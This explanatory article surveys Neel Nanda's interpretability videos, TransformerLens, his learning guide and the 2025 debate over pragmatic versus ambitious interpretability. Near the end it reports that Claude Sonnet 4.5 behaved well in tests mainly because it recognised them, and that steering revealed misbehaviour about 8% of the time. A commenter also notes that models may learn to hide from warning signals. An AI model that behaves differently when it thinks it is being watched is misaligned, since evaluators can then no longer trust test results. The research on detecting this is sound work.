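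The network builds the rotation method during the second phase, when ordinary training curves show no progress. The sum of its squared weights falls over the same period. This suggests that weight decay is the cause, because rotation fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorising does. In the third phase, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes this remnant as noise that interferes with the general method. Test accuracy jumps once the noise is small enough.

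The measures explain the jump but don't predict it. Someone watching the network at epoch 2,000 could not compute restricted loss, because it depends on frequencies that the researchers found in the finished network. The researchers say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small model. The Fourier transform is particularly suited to modular addition, and most tasks have no similar mathematical tool ready to use.

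### Recovering positions without being given them

Nanda began his first research recording, the 98-minute *Real-Time Research Recording* (2022), without a finished paper to reproduce. He trained a small model without a positional embedding to output the previous token at every position, which it can do only if it identifies which token came just before. A two-layer model learned to do it.

A causal mask can give a model information about position even without positional embeddings, because the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Purdue University's *Notebook 2* shows attention with neither positions nor a mask, which gives the same weights for "The cat sat down" and "sat The down cat", just in a different order. When a viewer guessed that a model couldn't work out positions without the mask, Nanda agreed, since the positions would then be symmetric.

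The mask could reveal position if, for example, a head spreads its attention evenly and the first token carries a recognisable mark. At position n the head gives the first token a weight of 1/n, so the amount of the mark it copies is 1 at the first position, 0.5 at the second, 0.33 at the third and 0.25 at the fourth. The MLP layer can turn that amount into a vector for each position, and a head in the second layer can use those vectors to attend one place back. Neighbouring positions are harder to tell apart later in the sequence, because the amount differs by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3 but by only 0.0004 between positions 50 and 51.

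In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu reports that a model with a single attention layer and no positional embeddings can't reliably copy an earlier token by its position, which suggests why a second layer helps.

Nanda's model may have used another method. One viewer said that by the end of the video the first MLP layer was producing fairly clean positional embeddings, which fits the illustration but doesn't show how the model made them. According to the *Tutorials* page for TransformerLens, the library Nanda was using, the notebook only "makes a start" on the analysis. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), which studied larger models, found that vectors at nearby positions tend to be more similar, because later positions draw on more tokens than earlier ones. In principle, a model could recover the order from those similarities instead.

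Arthur Conmy pointed out in the comments that an earlier paper had found the effect across different architectures and datasets. Nanda replied that he hadn't seen that paper when he made the video.

### Fifteen minutes of loss spikes

Nanda spent about 15 minutes of the recording on a training problem in which the loss kept jumping up when it should have fallen. A viewer called MadHatter later traced the problem to one word in the learning-rate schedule, the rule that sets how large each training step is.

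Training usually starts with small updates and builds up to full-size ones. With a limit of 100 steps, the multiplier should be the smaller of 1 and step/100, so that it rises to 0.5 at step 50 and 1 at step 100, then stays there. Nanda's code used "max" instead of "min", so the multiplier stayed at 1 for the first 100 steps and then kept growing, to 2 at step 200 and 10 at step 1,000. Training was stable for a while and then became unstable. MadHatter changed "max" to "min", reran the notebook and got a much smoother curve.

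The notebook Nanda published still contained the error, and the viewer could find it because the code was public. The result holds because the model learned the task despite the bad schedule. A finished paper would leave out a mistake like this, which shows that an experienced researcher can look at a problem for fifteen minutes without finding the cause.

The other research recordings are longer. *real-time research walkthrough*, on the mover heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, lasts almost five hours across two parts. Another pair, which lasts about two and a half hours in total, covers how a one-layer language model balances brackets. The model has to track how many brackets are open, so these videos also concern what attention can count.

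"Real-time" describes the pace of these videos, and there is no sign that Nanda streamed any of them live. He described the first as an experiment in "recording and publishing" himself, and a viewer who enjoyed it suggested he also try livestreams.

### Known answers and open questions

Nanda and Smith knew before they opened their notebook that the answer was a handful of waves, so they could choose the right tool, the Fourier transform, at once. Viewers learn how to check an explanation thoroughly, but the hardest step to think of, choosing that tool, was already settled. The original work began with much less knowledge. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, built a minimal version of the task and noticed the repeating patterns inside the model. Nanda wrote under the positional video that he "did not expect modular addition to be being solved with trig identities".

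The positional recording is more useful for seeing how a researcher decides what to do next. In the comments, Nanda recommended forming a guess about how the model works, testing it and revising it. If there is nothing to base a guess on, he suggested running a standard set of tools and forming one from the results, an approach he called valid but harder. He also warned against becoming overconfident in a wrong idea.

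The videos still give a selective picture of research. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda says that he picked a small, self-contained toy question because it would be good to record, and that he wouldn't have published the video if it had been too much of a mess. Viewers see wrong turns, but in a project that gave a clear result in 98 minutes. They don't see a question that fails after three weeks or gets dropped for a better one. Two of the paper's own authors carried out the replication, so it makes the method easy to follow but isn't an independent check. 575-lab's run is better evidence that the grokking itself is reproducible.

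### The library behind the videos

Nanda made the positional recording partly to test TransformerLens, then called EasyTransformer. He had started the library after leaving Anthropic because open-source tools were good for running and training models but did little to help researchers look inside them. Its design borrows heavily from Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. The grokking paper also used the library, according to the TransformerLens project page.

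TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows how to read and change a model's internal values. The command `run_with_cache` runs GPT-2 small on a 33-token sentence and saves every internal value. A reader can then extract the first layer's attention weights, a 33-by-33 grid for each of twelve heads, and see which tokens each head attended to.

To change a value, the researcher writes a short function that takes the original numbers and returns new ones, and passes it to `run_with_hooks`. The demo sets the value vectors of one first-layer head to zero. (The code switches off head 8, not head 7 as written in the text.) The loss on the sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the model gives the correct next token about a quarter of its previous probability, on a geometric average. The head clearly matters for this sentence, but the rise in loss doesn't show what the head does.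 Zero may also be an unusual input for later layers, which would account for some of the damage.

A second example in the notebook copies values between runs on two sentences that differ only in whether Mary or John gives away the milk. The logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" is 4.276 when Mary gives it and −2.738 when John does. The notebook runs the second sentence repeatedly, each time replacing the residual stream at one layer and one position with its value from the first. Early in the model, only a replacement at the repeated name restores the answer "John". After heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) have moved the information, a replacement at the final token restores it instead. A viewer can reproduce this part of the indirect-object circuit in a few lines of code.

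Nanda wanted TransformerLens to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible. The library's demo refers readers to his recording of himself doing research, where they can see how well this works in practice. The grokking notebook gives little explanation, and the documentation recommends watching the video series alongside it.

Other people now maintain the library. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), Jonah Larson, the library's primary maintainer since February 2026, announced a new model loader that covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The two commands above still work, according to the migration guide. However, the new loader keeps a model's original weights, while the old one adjusted them in ways that make some analyses easier. A viewer who moves an old notebook to the new loader may therefore get different internal values from those in the video,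 unless they turn on a compatibility mode. Larson plans to remove the old model class in the next major version, and notebooks that depend on it will then need an older version of the library.

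## How newcomers use the channel, and what is known of its effect

Nanda's September 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, is the clearest account of how he wants newcomers to use the videos. He thinks they should learn the minimum and pick up the rest by doing research. The first of his three stages covers the basics and should take a month at most. The learner codes a simple transformer, practises the main techniques and gets a rough idea of the literature. The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. In the third, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks and moves to a new project after each sprint unless the current one is going very well.

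The channel comes up in the first two stages. Nanda recommends the two transformer tutorials to anyone unsure where to start. He offers the research recordings as examples of how small an exploratory project can be and how fast to work. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick. He mentions the paper walkthroughs in a single line of his advice on reading, below a list of his favourite papers.

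Nanda says "academic types" often spend months reading papers before they write any code, and his advice is "Don't do it." He tells learners to alternate reading with coding, skim most papers, and read at least one carefully and in full. A three-hour walkthrough could help with that one paper, but watching all the walkthroughs before writing any code would be the mistake he warns against.

### What AI tutors leave for long videos to do

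Much of the guide is about learning with chatbots. Nanda suggests giving a chatbot *A Mathematical Framework* and asking it for exercises, or summarising a paper in one's own words and asking the chatbot to criticise the summary. Chatbots tend to flatter, so he advises learners to pretend that someone else wrote the summary. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that language models lower the barrier to entering a field because they are already about as good as a junior person. He expected this part of his advice to go out of date quickly, and newer models have since replaced the ones he recommended.

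For coding, he sends people to ARENA, a set of exercises by Callum McDougall, who was lead author on *Copy Suppression*. In one chapter learners build a transformer from scratch, as they do in Nanda's own notebook, and later chapters cover the tools for reading and changing a model's internal values. He tells learners to use a chatbot only as a tutor for these exercises and not to paste in its code.

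Chatbots are now close substitutes for the tutorials. A learner stuck on the attention mask can ask a chatbot about that exact line of code, which isn't possible with a recording. The paper walkthroughs still contain material that a summary would miss, often the opinions of people who worked on the paper.

The research recordings are the hardest part of the channel to replace. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback. Feedback takes minutes or hours for debugging, weeks for choosing the next experiment or knowing when to drop an idea, and months for coming up with good ideas. To get feedback sooner, he suggests writing down what a mentor will say before asking, or stopping after a paper's introduction to predict the methods and results. Viewers can do the same with a recording by pausing it and guessing what Nanda will try next.

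### What viewers have reported

Five people watched the first research recording, on positional embeddings, together. They paused it to make predictions and asked for a second part. Another viewer noticed possible mistakes in their own experiments. They had been multiplying and plotting matrices without any theory of what the network was doing, and didn't know what to do with an interesting picture when one appeared. This is the most specific report of someone learning a research habit from the channel. The same viewer complained that the code-completion tool Copilot filled in details that Nanda didn't explain. Nanda replied that he might turn it off.

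Viewers gave mixed reports of Nanda's reading of *A Mathematical Framework*. A master's student in AI with a background in mathematics had tried the paper before with little success. After going through it for a reading group and watching the video, the student felt they understood the overall results well. The student found it most helpful to hear which parts of the mathematics mattered and which, such as tensor products, did not. Another viewer called the video fantastic but still hadn't figured out the paper and planned to watch the video again. This viewer had the most trouble with induction heads and wanted more examples and a better way of drawing the diagrams.

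Some newcomers aren't planning a research career. One commenter on the guide had been studying language models and interpretability since coming across one of the videos. They were busy with children and probably wouldn't apply to MATS, but meant to keep learning for fun.

A few viewers have published work based on what they learned. *GPT-2 From Scratch* presents a finished model in an online portfolio, with a public notebook and a link to Nanda's video. Another viewer turned the tutorial into a long post for other learners, *transformers explained again*. Finished code is firmer evidence of learning than a comment, since it takes hours of work and other people can run it. It shows that these learners could build a transformer, but not that they could do research on one.

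The channel's audience is large for such a small field. On 29 March 2025 it had 6,760 subscribers, and part 1 of the modular addition tutorial had 4,379 views and 109 likes, two years after Nanda posted it. In September 2025 Wiblin said the reading of *A Mathematical Framework* had 30,000 views. He put the number of people working on interpretability in the hundreds, so most of those views probably came from people outside the field. View counts don't measure how much of a video people watched.

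The comments can't establish the channel's effect, because people who write under Nanda's posts are interested enough to be reading them, and those who gave up after twenty minutes rarely come back to say so. Nobody tested viewers before and after, or compared them with people who spent the same three hours reading the paper. The master's student had also prepared for a reading group, so even in that case the video may deserve only part of the credit.

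### The people Nanda has mentored

Nanda has also mentored about 50 people over four years. According to 80,000 Hours, seven of them now do important work at frontier AI companies, and several others have important government or regulatory roles. Their careers are weak evidence of the channel's effect, because they had far more help than videos provide. They met Nanda regularly, usually through MATS, where he could suggest a project, tell them when to abandon it and look for errors in their results. He writes in the guide that he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

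Nanda also chose the people he mentored. People who join his MATS group prepare part-time for three weeks and then do a research sprint, which largely decides who stays for the main research phase. Those who stay might have done well without him, so the career figures can't isolate the effect of his mentoring either. Nanda reports that the median participant rated the early phase as worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done with the time. Most participants in the early phase don't go on to the main one, so the rating doesn't come only from those who were selected, but it is still self-reported.

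### The 2025 talks and the turn to pragmatic work

In autumn 2025 Nanda began posting some of what he teaches these trainees. In "The Story of Mech Interp", he gives his MATS group a stylised history of the field. In "What Matters Right Now In Mechanistic Interpretability?", he gives trainees in the programme's ninth round an overview of the field and what had changed by October 2025. Viewers who know the field only from the older videos probably need this one most.

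A third talk is about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Many older methods explain how a model predicts one token, but a reasoning model's answer can depend on thousands of tokens, each drawn partly at random. Nanda argues in the guide that these models require a major rethink of existing methods. In one newer approach, researchers experiment on the written working. For example, they delete a certain kind of sentence whenever the model produces it, have the model write a replacement, and see how the rest changes.

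The talks came as his team at Google DeepMind was turning from trying to fully reverse engineer models to working on measurable safety problems. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) advises trying the simplest methods first and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a way to check the findings.

Its main example is a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising a test. Nanda describes the fix as taking the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and subtracting its activations on one such as "you are talking to a real user". The researchers then subtract a scaled copy of this difference from the model's activations while it runs, with the scale setting the strength, a technique called steering.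 With this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Researchers did not need to understand much of the model to do this, although Google DeepMind warns that side effects of the change itself are hard to rule out in such work.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to make them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. The team learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. It had expected a detector built from sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

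One reason the team doubts full reverse engineering is self-repair, the problem that backup heads caused in the indirect-object circuit. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the modular addition result had particularly inspired his early ambitions. He once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal". According to *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, he still thought in July 2026 that "we maybe need to be a bit more realistic" about understanding every messy detail.

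### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger quickly reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects future AI systems to look very different from today's. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

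Gao denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts, then measure how much worse the model gets. On the strictest tests of this kind, all existing methods score zero. He takes this to mean the field has plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could cite the same result to support Nanda's view.

His best evidence of progress is a comparison with the indirect-object circuit, whose heads have 1,664 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they trained new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small as it was. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models.

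A commenter on his post doubts that the goal makes sense, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. The commenter also doesn't see why the goal should still count as ambitious if it shrinks to giving more reliable answers to particular questions. Another commenter defends the ambitious work, arguing that developers who rely on a simple warning signal give the model an incentive to hide from it, and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

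Others object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, least of all within ten years. The reply was that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a related complaint that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources on the same tasks, the work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the company Goodfire, describes the hope of building frontier systems that people can understand.

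The pragmatic side's work has had more practical use so far. Gao's argument is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so results on today's models can't settle it. Google DeepMind calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and doesn't ask for it to stop.

### Which older videos still teach current skills

The transformer tutorials are the least dated, since both camps work on transformers. They also prepare viewers for steering, because someone who has built GPT-2 small will know where in the model to add a steering vector. In one exercise in the guide, the learner collects 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, takes the difference between GPT-2 small's average activations on the two sets, and adds it to the residual stream as the model generates text. Another language model then rates whether the text has become happier.

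The indirect-object walkthrough is still useful for its method. Nanda lists activation patching, which copies internal values between runs of a model, among the essential techniques. But he counts finding circuits among the field's past fads, and says a new project has to use the circuit to show something deeper about the model. He no longer recommends the kind of research covered in the modular addition videos, which studies small models trained on mathematical tasks and includes his own grokking work, because he doubts that further findings would carry over to real models. The videos are still a good lesson in checking an explanation in several ways, which he still asks newcomers to do.

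The value of the research recordings depends less on their subjects. Nanda still recommends them for the way he explores a problem, but the pace of the 2022 coding is out of date because he now wants researchers to write most of their code with AI help. Most of the older videos came out before sparse autoencoders became popular. Nanda considers it essential to know how to use one, and he sends newcomers to ARENA to learn.
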